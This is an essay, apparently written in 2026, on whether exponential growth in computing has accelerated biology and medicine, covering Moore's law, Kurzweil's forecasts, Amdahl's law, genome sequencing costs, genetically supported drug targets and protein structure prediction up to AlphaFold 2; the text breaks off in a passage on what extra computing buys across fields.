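# Do gains in computing power speed up biology, neuroscience and medicine?

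## The question, and how computers entered biology

Computing power, meaning the number of operations a computer can perform per second or in total for a task, has grown exponentially for more than sixty years. Biologists began using electronic computers almost as soon as the first ones ran. Medicine has also improved over those decades, but far more slowly, and new drugs became more expensive to find. The number approved per inflation-adjusted billion dollars of research spending halved about every nine years from 1950 to about 2010, a pattern called Eroom's law.

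People draw opposite conclusions from this mismatch. Some forecasters expect machine intelligence to bring on a singularity, a point at which technology changes too fast to foresee, and with it cures for most diseases. Critics answer that decades of exponentially faster computers should already have produced more. Defenders reply that computers have so far supplied calculation, and that machines able to do a researcher's job would contribute in a different way. Fisher and Severini argue in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that such disputes are mostly about the history and future of technological change, and only secondarily about the machines. If they are right, it makes sense to look closely at fields that adopted computing early.

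For medicine, the question is whether more computing leads to better scientific results, those results to better treatments, and those treatments to better health. A gain can be lost at any step. Extra computing doesn't help a laboratory that needs a measurement nobody has made. A good scientific result may not suggest a treatment. Chemists traced sickle-cell disease to abnormal haemoglobin in 1949, but US regulators didn't approve a drug for it until 1998, and that drug, hydroxyurea, was an old cancer medicine. A treatment can also have the intended effect on the blood while patients get worse. Pfizer's torcetrapib raised HDL, the "good" cholesterol. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil presented it as a sign of things to come in Scientific American's *Reprogramming Biology*, when Pfizer was spending a record $1 billion on its final trials. Pfizer stopped those trials in December 2006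 because more people were dying on the drug than off it.

### Moore's law and the law of accelerating returns

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, put the doubling time at one year, and in 1975 he revised it to two. The law describes an empirical trend and doesn't follow from any physical principle. Chip designers report that the industry has fallen somewhat behind that pace since about 2010.

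In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that Moore's law is one instance of a much broader pattern in biological and technological evolution. In his account, both work by positive feedback. Each stage produces more capable methods, which are used to create the next stage, so the rate of progress rises exponentially. As a process becomes more cost-effective, people also put more resources into it, and the rate of exponential growth itself increases. Any single method, which he calls a paradigm, eventually reaches its limits, and then a new one replaces it and exponential growth continues.

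Kurzweil's main evidence is a plot of the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year when he wrote. Integrated circuits were the fifth technology on the curve, after mechanical devices, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors, so Kurzweil was untroubled by his own prediction that Moore's law would end by 2019.

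Kurzweil then moves from computers to technology as a whole. He claims that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will see about twenty thousand years of progress at the rate of 2000. If the first decade runs at twice the 2000 rate, the second at four times and so on, the total is 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years. This estimate depends on the ten-year doubling, which Kurzweil supports with a list of milestones (fire, the wheel, the World Wide Web) rather than a measured quantity like speed per dollar.

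In the Scientific American essay, Kurzweil extended the argument to medicine. He wrote that biology was turning into an information technology, and that information technologies double their capacity and price-performance in less than a year, which means a thousandfold increase within a decade and a billionfold increase within 25 years. His forecasts about simulated brains and longer lives rest on the same reasoning. One of his favourite examples, reported in Fortune, is the Human Genome Project, which he says was 1% complete after seven years of a fifteen-year plan but still on schedule, because seven yearly doublings take 1% past 100%.

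When the completed genome produced fewer medical results than many had hoped, Kurzweil made a partial concession. In *The new era of health + medicine as info-tech* (2010), he describes the sequence as the start of "another even more daunting process, which is to understand it". He suggests that genes resemble lines of code in a program, and that one generally cannot match each line to one property of the program. He still maintains that knowledge of these processes is growing exponentially, but he gives numbers only for the data and its price, not for the understanding.

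### Whether one fast technology implies others

In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) argues against applying Moore's law to biotechnology and cognitive science, which he calls extrapolating an extrapolation. He points out that the law has held so well partly because chip makers adopted it as a road map and spent vast sums to stay on it. That history gives no reason to expect the same curve in the other two fields.

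One of Nordmann's examples is the "lab on a chip", a device that gets many more measurements out of a single drop of blood. Enthusiasts expected a second Moore's law in diagnosis, and some ethicists were already worrying about doctors who would routinely predict diseases they could not cure. Nordmann argues that nobody can do much with the extra data until pathology and physiology also advance, and that doctors already had more physiological information than they could put to good use.

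Nordmann's other example has held up less well. Brain-computer interfaces had gone from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 in 2006, and he mocked the inference that they would match speech by 2020, since users had to concentrate hard to send each bit and nobody knew enough about how thoughts correspond to brain activity. By 2023, surgically implanted electrodes and trained decoding software were turning paralysed people's attempted speech into text at 60 to 80 words a minute, about half the speed of conversation. The extrapolation was too optimistic about both the date and the speed, but it was much closer than Nordmann's tone would suggest.

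Ed Felten, a computer scientist, made a related argument in January 2018 on the blog of Princeton CITP, the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. Computing had improved roughly ten-billion-fold, he reckoned, at about 60% a year. Nobody values computing for its own sake, though, and attempts to convert it into things people do value seem to run into sharply diminishing returns. Each doubling helps somewhat with finding drugs or evaluating treatments, and the net result is that health grows more like his savings account, at a notional 1% interest, than like Moore's law. (Both curves are exponential. The word by itself says little about speed.)

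Felten uses the example of chess, where the ratings of the best programs rose in a nearly straight line for over thirty years while hardware and algorithms both improved exponentially. But the rating scale is logarithmic. Every 100 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by about 1.8, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. Whether chess programs improved "linearly" therefore depends on which of the two measures one cares about. Medicine leaves less room for this choice, since survival is measured in years.

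The AI researcher François Chollet (2012), in *The Singularity is not coming*, argues that discovery gets exponentially harder, so exponentially growing resources, including computing, produce only linear progress. He simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrived one after another, and each took the most valuable set of remaining discoveries they had enough effort to make. Averaged over 100 runs, the first researcher contributed 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. The model does show early researchers taking the easy, valuable discoveries, but it is weak support for the word "exponentially". The second researcher's impact is 39% of the first's and the third's is 79% of the second's, whereas in an exponential decline the ratio would stay the same. Chollet also says he chose the random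 distributions because he had no data. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, makes the broader philosophical argument that the growth assumptions behind a singularity lack adequate support.

Fast growth in computing therefore doesn't prove fast growth in medicine, though medicine need not be slow either. Determining how much computing has helped requires looking at what particular computations did.

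### What early computers did for biologists

*The Roots of Bioinformatics* (Searls, 2010) credits the statistician R. A. Fisher with the first use of a computer in biology. In a 1950 note on population genetics, Fisher thanked two colleagues for computing a table of solutions on EDSAC, an early stored-program machine at Cambridge.

The most celebrated biological calculation of that period needed no computer at all. In 1952 the Cambridge physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published five papers on how a nerve fibre fires. They had measured the sodium and potassium currents across the membrane of the squid's giant axon, a fibre thick enough to take an electrode inside, and had fitted equations to the way each current changed with voltage and time. The potassium conductance, for instance, varies as n⁴, where n is a number between 0 and 1 that obeys

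dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn

and the rates α and β depend on the voltage. The currents alter the voltage and the voltage alters the currents, so the only way to find out what the equations imply was to step through them a sliver of time at a time. Hodgkin and Huxley did this by hand and with mechanical calculators, as the Physiological Society recounts. Lecture slides from Carnegie Mellon University put the labour at eight hours for every five milliseconds of nerve signal.

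The calculation tested whether the two measured currents were enough to explain the signal, and they were. The computed impulse had the right shape, down to the small undershoot at the end, and it travelled along the fibre as a real one does. The calculation could not show what carried the currents. The historical review *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* notes that the 1952 papers never mention ion channels, the pores through which the sodium and potassium flow. Later experiments established that they exist. *A brief historical perspective* (Schwiening, 2012) dates the collaboration to 1939 and then 1946 to 1952, and a fast computer would have saved only weeks of that time.

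In protein crystallography, X-rays passing through a crystal scatter into a pattern of spots. Each spot corresponds to one wave in a long sum (a Fourier series) that gives the density of matter at every point in the molecule. A patient person can do the sum by hand for a small molecule. *The early days of structural biology at the Beijing Institute of Biophysics*, a memoir, describes judging spots by eye at a minute each, which took two weeks for a full set, and then adding up the series with printed strips of precalculated values. But a protein has thousands of spots, and the sum has to be repeated at thousands of points. John Kendrew's group at Cambridge used a computer for the first protein structure, the muscle protein myoglobin, in 1958, and published a much sharper version in 1960. The physical model of the 1960 version had nearly 2,600 atoms, according to *From wireframes to immersive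 reality*, a history of molecular graphics.

The structure could not have been solved without a computer, but computing had not been the main obstacle. The spots record how strong each wave is but not where its peaks fall, and the sum is useless without both. Kendrew's colleague Max Perutz solved this problem in about 1953 by attaching mercury to haemoglobin and comparing the patterns. *Wandering about allostery* puts the whole effort at more than twenty years. Once chemistry had provided the missing information, calculation became the bottleneck, the step that limits a process however much the others improve.

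In the same years the physicist George Gamow tried to work out by computing alone how DNA, with four letters, specifies proteins, which are built from twenty amino acids. In 1954 and 1955 he and the biologist Martynas Ycas spent hundreds of hours testing possible codes on MANIAC, the weapons computer at Los Alamos. Francis Crick, working on paper, found a more elegant candidate. He discarded the four of the 64 three-letter words that repeat a single letter and let only one of every three rotations of the rest carry meaning, which leaves (64 − 4)/3 = 20. Crick's code was wrong, and Marshall Nirenberg and other bench scientists worked out the real one in the early 1960s with cell extracts and radioactive tracers. Searls judges that no amount of modelling could have produced its full details.

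Margaret Dayhoff, an American chemist, took the opposite approach and began with the data. She had written programs to piece together a protein's sequence from overlapping fragments. In 1965 she and her colleagues published the *Atlas of Protein Sequence and Structure*, which collected the 65 or so sequences then available. Once the sequences were in one format, a computer could count the differences between species and use those counts to build family trees.

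Also in 1965, a group at Stanford that included the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg started DENDRAL, a program that used the weights of a molecule's fragments to work out which structures could have produced them. Its successor in medicine, MYCIN, was developed in the 1970s and applied several hundred if-then rules drawn from specialists to identify a patient's infection and choose antibiotics. In a blinded test on meningitis cases, reported in 1979, outside experts rated its prescriptions at least as highly as those of Stanford's own faculty. Hospitals never used it routinely, partly because each consultation required a long session of typing answers at a terminal, and partly because it was unclear who would be responsible for a mistake.

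The tools that did spread let biologists search other people's data. GenBank, a public database of DNA sequences, opened in 1982. In 1983 a computer comparison showed that a cancer gene from a monkey virus closely matched a human growth factor, an early clue that some tumours grow because a normal growth signal is stuck on. BLAST, released in 1990, made such comparisons routine. It looks for short matching stretches and extends only those, which is far faster than aligning a new sequence letter by letter with everything in the database, but it misses some distantly related sequences. A biologist with an unfamiliar gene could now get a reasonable guess at its function in minutes, then test it in a wet lab, a laboratory for physical experiments.

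By the late 1980s, some researchers hoped to answer certain questions without a wet lab. Christopher Langton, who worked on artificial life, used the phrase "in silico" in 1987 to announce a workshop at Los Alamos. In 1989 the Mexican mathematician Pedro Miramontes applied it to biological experiments run entirely on a computer.

### How much a faster step speeds up the whole

There is a simple formula for what happens when one part of a process gets faster. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the argument in 1967 about machines with many processors, but it holds for any sequence of steps. Suppose a project takes time T, a fraction f of it goes on the step that computing can help with, and computing makes that step s times faster. The helped part now takes fT/s and the rest still takes (1 − f)T. Dividing the old time by the new one, T cancels and leaves

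overall gain = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

As s grows, f/s approaches zero and the gain approaches 1/(1 − f), which it cannot exceed however much computing power increases.

If a drug takes 12 years to develop, with 4 spent on discovery and 8 on testing and approval, then f is one third.

| Discovery becomes | Total time | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times faster | 10 years | 1.2 times |
| 10 times faster | 8.4 years | 1.43 times |
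| infinitely fast | 8 years | 1.5 times |

If a project takes four years of discovery and eight years of other work, doubling the speed of discovery saves two years. Making discovery instantaneous rather than ten times faster saves less than five additional months. Halving the other eight years would save four years, as much as eliminating discovery.

The two Cambridge projects had values of f near opposite extremes. If hand calculation took Hodgkin and Huxley, say, one month in six years, f is about 0.014 and an infinitely fast computer would have made them 1.4% quicker. For Kendrew, once the mercury trick worked, f for the remaining job was close to 1, because the calculations would have taken longer than the rest of his career by hand. His results therefore came faster almost in proportion to the computer's speed.

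The formula also assumes that a better first step leaves the later steps unchanged, which may well be false in medicine. Suppose one in ten of the drugs that enter human trials succeeds. Each approval then takes ten rounds of trials on average, nine of which fail. If better discovery raised the success rate to one in five, the number of rounds per approved drug would halve, even if each trial took as long as before. The table above doesn't account for this. Faster discovery can also send more failures into trials, if a company finds candidates faster but chooses them no better. Which of these happens depends on predictive validity, which is how well a result in cells, animals or software correlates with what later happens in patients.

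## Genome sequencing: costs fell faster than the cost of computing

Sequencing a genome means reading the order of the chemical bases in its DNA. There are four types of base, and one copy of the human genome contains about 3 billion bases in total. The international Human Genome Project produced the first human sequence between 1990 and 2003. The US spent about $2.7 billion on the project, but that sum also paid for gene maps, animal genomes and ethics research. The National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which led the US effort, estimates that the first human sequence cost between $500 million and $1 billion. In 2026 one manufacturer advertises human genome sequencing for $60. Sequencing is therefore the best example in support of the view that biology can keep up with computing.

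### The cost curve

The sequencing centres that NHGRI funds reported their costs from 2001 to 2022. Wetterstrand and LoTempio give the full series in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*. The last column below shows how far the cost would have fallen if it had halved every two years, in line with Moore's law.

| Period | Cost per genome | Actual fall | Fall at Moore's law pace |
|---|---|---|---|
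| Sept 2001 to Oct 2007 | $95.3 million to $7.1 million | 13-fold | 8-fold |
| Jan 2008 to Jan 2012 | $3.1 million to $7,666 | 400-fold | 4-fold |
| Jan 2012 to May 2022 | $7,666 to $562 | 14-fold | 36-fold |

Over the whole period, the cost of sequencing fell about 170,000-fold, compared with 1,300-fold under Moore's law. Nearly all of that difference arose in the four years after January 2008, when the centres replaced Sanger sequencing, the method used in the Human Genome Project, with "next-generation" machines. Costs fell slightly faster than Moore's law before the switch, and more slowly in the decade after 2012.

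Rob Carlson, who writes on the economics of biotechnology, predicted in 2003 that sequencing would improve at least as fast as Moore's law, and The Economist later named plots of this kind Carlson curves. He was right about the overall improvement, but its pace was very uneven. *The real cost of sequencing* (Muir, Li et al., 2016) explains long exponential trends much as Kurzweil does, as a series of S-curves, one for each technology. This fits the data well, but nobody could have predicted the size of the 2008 jump by extending the earlier points.

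Funding and planning also helped lower the cost, as they did for chips. NHGRI estimated that a good draft genome in 2004 took 100 Sanger machines three to four months and cost about $10 million. The agency began funding new methods to cut the cost to $100,000 within five years, and the cost at its centres fell below that in the second half of 2009.

Figures after May 2022 come from manufacturers. Illumina, the market leader, reached $200 per genome in about 2023, according to Komadina's *The Evolution of DNA Sequencing Costs*. Its competitor Element Biosciences announced a $100 genome in February 2026, according to Human Progress' *San Diego Startup Goes Toe to Toe with Gene Sequencing Giant Illumina* (2026). Ultima Genomics (2026) announced the $60 genome on 20 October.

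These prices can't be used to extend the NHGRI series, because the companies count different things. In March 2008, Applied Biosystems (2008) said it had sequenced a human genome for less than $60,000, while NHGRI's figure for April was $1.35 million. Quality also varies. Illumina, which competes with Ultima, claims that its machines identify genetic differences more accurately than Ultima's earlier model.

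### What chemistry did and what computers did

In Sanger sequencing, an enzyme copies a DNA fragment in a mixture that includes some defective bases, each with a coloured dye. A copy stops growing when it picks up a defective base, so the reaction produces copies of every length. An electric field pulls the copies through a thin tube, shortest first, and a detector records their colours. Each tube handles one fragment at a time.

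Next-generation machines sequence millions or billions of DNA fragments at once. In the most common design, the fragments sit on a glass surface. The machine adds one base to each fragment, photographs the surface, and repeats the cycle. Each photograph shows one more base of every fragment, so packing the fragments more densely gives more sequence for nearly the same chemicals and time.

Chemistry and optics still determine how fast sequencing runs. According to the blog Omics! Omics! (2026), Ultima's new machine pairs one optical scanner with two chemistry stations. Chemistry and scanning take about equally long, so one wafer can react while the other is scanned. The machine also has more computing power than its predecessor to handle the faster flow of data.

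The NHGRI curve mostly measures the cost of these laboratory steps. NHGRI counts labour, chemicals, machines and initial data processing, but excludes assembly, alignment and interpretation, which require most of the computing. From 2008 onwards, it also assumes that a reference genome already exists. Computers were still essential, because a sequencing machine produces only short stretches of sequence, called reads, with no indication of where in the genome they came from.

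Assembling a new genome from reads takes several steps:

1. The laboratory breaks many copies of the genome at random places and sequences the pieces. If N reads of length L cover a genome of length G, each base appears in c = NL/G reads on average, and the chance that a given base appears in none is about e^(−c). NHGRI's figure for Sanger sequencing is c = 6, which takes about 33 million reads of 550 bases and misses 0.25% of the genome, or some 7 million bases.
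2. A program looks for reads whose ends match. Comparing every pair of 33 million reads would take about 500 trillion comparisons, so the program first builds an index of short "words" and compares only reads that share some.
3. It merges overlapping reads into longer stretches, called contigs, and takes a vote at each position to remove errors.
4. It puts the contigs in order, using pairs of reads that came from opposite ends of one fragment of known length.

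About half of the human genome consists of sequences that occur many times. If a read is shorter than the repeat it came from, it fits equally well in several places, and a faster computer can't determine which is right. The Human Genome Project reduced this problem by mapping large pieces of DNA before sequencing them. Even so, its 2003 sequence covered only a little over 90% of the genome, according to NHGRI's *Human Genome Project*. Researchers filled in most of the rest by 2022, largely thanks to machines that produce reads many thousands of bases long.

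Most sequencing since then has skipped assembly. A program aligns each read to the reference genome and lists the places where the person differs from it. Short reads need about 30-fold coverage, partly because everyone has two copies of each chromosome and the program must tell a real difference in one copy from a reading error. That coverage takes about 900 million reads of 100 bases. The classic alignment method compares every base of a read with every base of the reference, which would take 2.7 × 10²⁰ comparisons, or about 8,500 years at a billion per second. Newer programs index the reference once and look up each read in the index. Muir and colleagues found that better algorithms had cut the running time of alignment programs exponentially over 40 years, at about the pace of Moore's law.

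Storage became a burden as sequencing got cheaper. The Sequence Read Archive, a public database, grew about 600,000-fold, from 47 gigabytes in May 2007 to 27.9 petabytes in February 2024, according to *Snowflake Data Warehouse for Large-Scale and Diverse Biological Data Management and Analysis*.

There is no single year in which analysis began to cost more than sequencing. Sboner and colleagues (2011) expected analysis to be the larger part of a project's cost by about 2020. *Bioinformatics Workflow for Clinical Whole Genome Sequencing at Partners HealthCare Personalized Medicine* gives a US clinical laboratory's costs, which allow a rough check. In 2016 the laboratory spent $77 per genome on computing, $128 on staff time to process the data and about $40 on a year's storage. The total was $245, while sequencing cost more than $1,000. If the total had stayed the same, it would have overtaken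 Illumina's advertised price for sequencing in about 2023. Computing has become cheaper since 2016, but the staff time alone would now cost twice as much as sequencing a genome with Ultima's technology. These figures exclude the cost of the specialist who decides what the result means for the patient.

### Promises and results

When scientists announced the draft genome at the White House in June 2000, President Clinton said it would revolutionise the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases. According to *Advancing drug discovery using the power of the human genome*, the project's 2001 paper cited a prediction of several thousand drug targets. In NHGRI's *New Grants Drive Development of Rapid, Cost-Effective Sequencing Technologies* (2008), the agency's acting director still expected cheap sequencing to bring "an age of personalized medicine".

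Prenatal testing is the clearest success. A pregnant woman's blood contains short fragments of DNA from the placenta, which usually match the fetus. If they make up 10% of the fragments and the fetus has three copies of chromosome 21 instead of two, the blood contains about 5% more DNA from chromosome 21 than normal. A laboratory can detect such a small excess by sequencing millions of fragments, aligning them to the reference genome and counting how many come from each chromosome, without knowing what any gene does. In a trial of nearly 16,000 women, published in 2015, this test found all 38 cases of Down's syndrome, while standard screening found 30. It raised a false alarm in 0.06% of unaffected pregnancies, compared with 5.4% for standard screening. The test would have been unaffordable before sequencing became cheap.

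Sequencing has also changed how doctors diagnose rare diseases, many of which result from a fault in a single gene. In the pilot of England's 100,000 Genomes Project, reported in 2021, about a quarter of patients received a genetic diagnosis, often after years of inconclusive tests. About a quarter of those diagnoses immediately affected care. Many of the others gave families an explanation but no treatment, because most rare diseases have no approved one.

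In cancer the results are mixed. Systematic sequencing of tumours showed in 2002 that about half of melanomas carry a mutation in the gene BRAF, and US regulators approved a drug against the mutant protein in 2011. In its main trial, 84% of patients were alive after six months, compared with 64% on chemotherapy, although most tumours later became resistant. It is harder to match existing drugs to a tumour's mutations regardless of the organ it is in. The French SHIVA trial randomly assigned 195 patients with advanced cancer to a drug matched this way or to their doctor's choice of treatment. The disease progressed after a median of 2.3 months with matched drugs and 2.0 months with the doctor's choice, which is not a meaningful difference. Hospitals still sequence tumours, and they now have better drugs to choose from. The Dutch foundation Hartwig uses whole tumour genomes to find treatments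 and trials for patients, according to a June 2026 announcement by Ultima Genomics, but the announcement contains no survival figures.

### Why reading a sequence does not tell what it does

A typical person differs from the reference genome at 4 to 5 million places, and most of these differences are harmless. Protein-coding segments make up only about 1.5% of the genome. Biologists can use the genetic code to work out how a mutation in these segments changes the protein, though often not whether the change matters. The other 98.5% has no comparable code. Some of this DNA controls when and where genes are active, and its effect can depend on the cell type and stage of development.

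Genome-wide association studies compare the DNA of many people with and without a disease to find differences linked to it. They usually identify a region rather than a gene, because people inherit neighbouring differences together. In 2007 such studies linked differences inside the gene FTO to obesity, and laboratories spent years investigating FTO. Experiments published in 2014 and 2015 showed that the differences affect other genes, one of them about half a million bases away.

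Sequencing more people makes the list of regions longer, but researchers still have to find out what each region does, usually by altering it in living cells. Kurzweil conceded this limit in 2010. Researchers also train models on such experiments, hoping to predict the results of new ones.

### Drug targets with genetic support

Even incomplete knowledge of a gene can help a company choose which protein to attack with a drug. Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, tested this on 29,476 pairs of a drug target and a disease from a commercial database of drug programmes. They counted a pair as genetically supported if human studies had linked the target's gene to the same disease or a very similar one, which was true of 2,166 pairs. They then compared success rates:

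relative success = (share of supported pairs that reached the market) / (share of unsupported pairs that did)

Drugs with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely as those without it to get from the first human trials to approval. The ratio rose to 3.7 when the evidence came from diseases caused by a single gene, where researchers can be more confident that they have the right one. The advantage was greatest in the second and third phases of trials, which test whether a drug works, as one would expect if genetic evidence is a better predictor than animal tests. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, had found a similar advantage, more than twofold where the causal gene was clear.

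The studies looked back at past programmes, and in most cases the genetic evidence appeared only after the programme had begun, so it is unlikely that companies just tried harder on targets with genetic support. For the same reason, according to *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics*, nobody yet knows how much companies would gain by choosing targets this way from the start. King and colleagues did find that the advantage held for later successes, but only for single-gene diseases.

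A ratio of 2.6 also doesn't mean that a newly discovered gene is likely to lead to a drug. When two large studies raised the number of genes associated with type 2 diabetes from 217 to 862, only 2 of the 645 new genes were targets of approved diabetes drugs. Minikel and colleagues contrast this with single-gene forms of diabetes, for which 4 of the 19 genes responsible were targets of approved diabetes drugs.

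Around 2010 the magazine Discover argued against Kurzweil that "acceleration alone isn't enough to build the future", because sequencing costs had collapsed but hardly any drugs based on the genome existed. On numbers alone, that criticism still holds. US regulators approved 27 new drugs in 2000 and 50 in 2024, and approvals per research dollar have not come close to matching the fall in sequencing costs. But cures could never have increased 170,000-fold, because there aren't that many diseases.

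The small overall effect is also partly a matter of use. Suppose unsupported programmes succeed with probability p, supported ones with probability 2.6p, and a share g of all programmes has support. The average success rate is then

p(1 − g) + 2.6pg = p(1 + 1.6g)

Minikel and colleagues found genetic support for 4.8% of the pairs of drug target and disease then in human trials, so genetics would raise the overall success rate by less than 8%. The rate would rise by 160% if every programme had such support and the ratio of success rates with and without it stayed the same.

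Programmes that did start from genetic evidence took an average of 13 years from the discovery to the first trial and 21 years to approval. At that pace, discoveries from the first large association studies, in about 2007, would reach patients around 2028. One discovery from those studies that has already reached patients linked the gene BCL11A to the amount of fetal haemoglobin that adults produce. Fetal haemoglobin protects people with sickle-cell disease. In December 2023 US regulators approved Casgevy, a treatment that edits the patient's own blood stem cells to reduce BCL11A's activity. In the trial, 29 of 31 patients had no severe pain crisis for at least a year. Patients need chemotherapy first, and the US list price is $2.2 million.

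## Protein structure prediction: where computing and data together solved a problem

A protein is a chain of amino acids, typically a few hundred long, that folds into a particular shape soon after a cell makes it. The shape largely determines what the protein can bind to and therefore what it does. In the early 1960s the biochemist Christian Anfinsen unfolded an enzyme in a test tube, let it refold with no help from the cell, and found that it worked again. This suggested that the sequence of amino acids alone determines the shape, so a computer given the sequence should in principle be able to predict the shape.

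Predicting protein structures computationally was worth trying because cheap sequencing has produced billions of protein sequences, but experimenters need months or years to determine one structure. By 2021 they had determined the structures of only about 100,000 different proteins, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021).

In 1969 the biologist Cyrus Levinthal estimated that a moderate-sized protein has about 10³⁰⁰ possible configurations. A computer that tried a trillion of them per second would need more than 10²⁸⁰ years. Finding the lowest-energy shape of a chain is also NP-hard in general (*Citizen Science in European Research Infrastructures*, 2024), so nobody expects to find a method that is fast for every conceivable chain. But real proteins mostly fold within seconds, and many within milliseconds, so they can't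 be trying configurations at random. Researchers could therefore either simulate the physical process or look for patterns in the structures that experimenters had already solved.

### Simulating the physics

A molecular dynamics simulation starts with the position of every atom in a protein and the water around it. The program calculates the force on each atom using a set of approximate formulas called a force field, moves every atom to where it would be about two femtoseconds (2 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds) later, and repeats. Simulating a microsecond of protein motion takes about 500 million steps, and a millisecond takes about 500 billion.

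In 1998 Yong Duan and Peter Kollman simulated one microsecond of the motion of a 36-amino-acid piece of the protein villin. The best other simulations of the time covered about a hundredth as long, and this one took two months on a supercomputer, according to *Bridging Molecular Docking to Molecular Dynamics in Exploring Ligand-Protein Recognition Process*. The protein began to collapse and form helices, but it didn't finish folding, as *When fast is better* notes.

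The chemist Vijay Pande's group at Stanford divided the work among volunteers through Folding@home, which began in October 2000 as a screen saver that ran simulations on idle home computers. *Folding@Home and Genome@Home* (2009) reports that one processor could simulate about a nanosecond per day, and that 40,000 participants contributed 10,000 processor-years in roughly the first year. At that rate, they could simulate three to four milliseconds in total, though split across thousands of short simulations.

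Short simulations can still be informative because folding is partly a matter of chance. If a protein takes an average time τ to fold, and its chance of folding in the next instant doesn't depend on how long it has been unfolded, then M runs of a much shorter length t should contain about Mt/τ folding events. For a protein that folds in 10 microseconds on average, 10,000 runs of 10 nanoseconds each should contain about ten. But the folding motion itself takes time, so very short runs catch only the quickest folding events.

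The company D. E. Shaw Research instead built a supercomputer, Anton, with chips designed only for molecular dynamics. In *Atomic-Level Characterization of the Structural Dynamics of Proteins*, Shaw, Maragakis and colleagues (2010) used it to fold a small protein from a fully extended chain in a 100-microsecond run, and to simulate another, already folded, for a millisecond. The longest simulations had become a thousand times longer in 12 years, while Moore's law alone would have made them 64 times longer. A year later, in *How fast-folding proteins fold*, Lindorff-Larsen, Piana and colleagues simulated 12 proteins on Anton with the same force field, and all of them repeatedly folded to their correct structures.

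This was a success for raw computing power, but the 12 proteins had at most about 80 residues and folded unusually fast. Larger proteins can take thousands of times longer to fold, and each simulated step needs more computation because there are more atoms. A faster machine also doesn't correct errors in the force field, which *Systematic Validation of Protein Force Fields against Experimental Data* identifies as the other main limit on such simulations.

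Simulation has remained useful for studying how proteins move, although most predicted structures came from other methods. It also needs much less hardware than it once did. *Structural biology in the age of X-ray free-electron lasers and exascale computing* describes a simulation of a small virus that needed 256 supercomputer nodes in 2006 and now runs on a single graphics processor.

### Learning from known structures

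The other approach relies on evolution. If a mutation enlarges one of two residues that touch in the folded protein, the protein may stop working unless a second mutation makes the other smaller. Over millions of years, residues that touch therefore tend to change together. A program can line up the sequences of the same protein from thousands of species and find pairs of positions that vary together, which are probably close in space.

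DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, applied neural networks to this idea. According to *Before and after AlphaFold2*, the first AlphaFold, in 2018, predicted the distances between residues, and a separate procedure then adjusted the chain to fit those distances. AlphaFold 2, which followed in 2020, produces the positions of the atoms directly. It works as follows:

1. The program searches sequence databases for relatives of the protein and lines them up in a table, with one row per sequence and one column per residue. It also looks for known structures of similar proteins, though it can manage without them.
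2. It sets up a second table with an entry for every pair of residues, which will hold information about how they are positioned relative to each other.
3. Both tables pass through 48 blocks of a network called the Evoformer. In each block, columns that vary together in the first table change the matching entries in the second, and the second table in turn influences how the network processes the first. The network also compares pairs in groups of three. If residue A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C, and the network adjusts entries that conflict.
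4. A structure module turns the tables into a shape. It treats each residue as a small rigid triangle. *AlphaFold2 and its applications in the fields of biology and medicine* explains that all the triangles start at the same point with the same orientation, and eight rounds of adjustment move and rotate them into place. The chain may come apart while this happens, which lets the network correct one region without dragging the rest along.
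5. The result goes back through the whole network three more times. The program also estimates how accurate each part of the structure is.

A final step applies a conventional force field, which removes impossible bond angles and overlapping atoms. Jumper and colleagues found that this step does not make the structure more accurate.

DeepMind trained its network on experimental structures released by April 2018, adjusting it to reduce the distance between the predicted and true atom positions. The team then ran the network on about 350,000 sequences with no known structure, kept the most confident predictions, and trained a new network on both these predictions and the experimental structures.

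AlphaFold 2 competed in 2020 in CASP, a contest held every two years in which groups predict protein structures that experimenters have solved but not yet published. Its median error for the protein backbone, leaving out the worst-fitting 5% of residues, was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best group's median error was 2.8 ångströms. On a larger set of structures published after the cut-off date for its training data, AlphaFold 2's median error was 1.46 ångströms. Predicting the structure of a protein of 384 residues took about a minute on one graphics processor, plus the time for the database search.

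An academic group soon came close to the same accuracy with a network built on related ideas, described in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*. So the result didn't depend on a resource that only Google had.

### How much of the improvement came from computing

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, tried to measure what extra computing buys in five fields. In each, they found that performance rose roughly in a straight line as computing rose exponentially:

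score = a + b × log₁₀(computing)

| Field | Change with ten times more computing | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 rating points | 88% |
| Go | 246 rating points | 49% |
| Temperature forecast, 3 days ahead | 0.33 °F less error | 94% |
| Offshore oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |
| Protein structure | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |

The weather figures are the easiest to interpret. The US weather agency's computing power grew nearly a trillion-fold between 1956 and 2017, and the error of its three-day forecast fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017. The oil figure is harder to believe, because BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold, and a gain of 43 percentage points per tenfold increase would add more than 200 points to its drilling success rate. This is possible only because the model also includes an assumed 14-point fall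 in the success rate each year as the easy wells run out.

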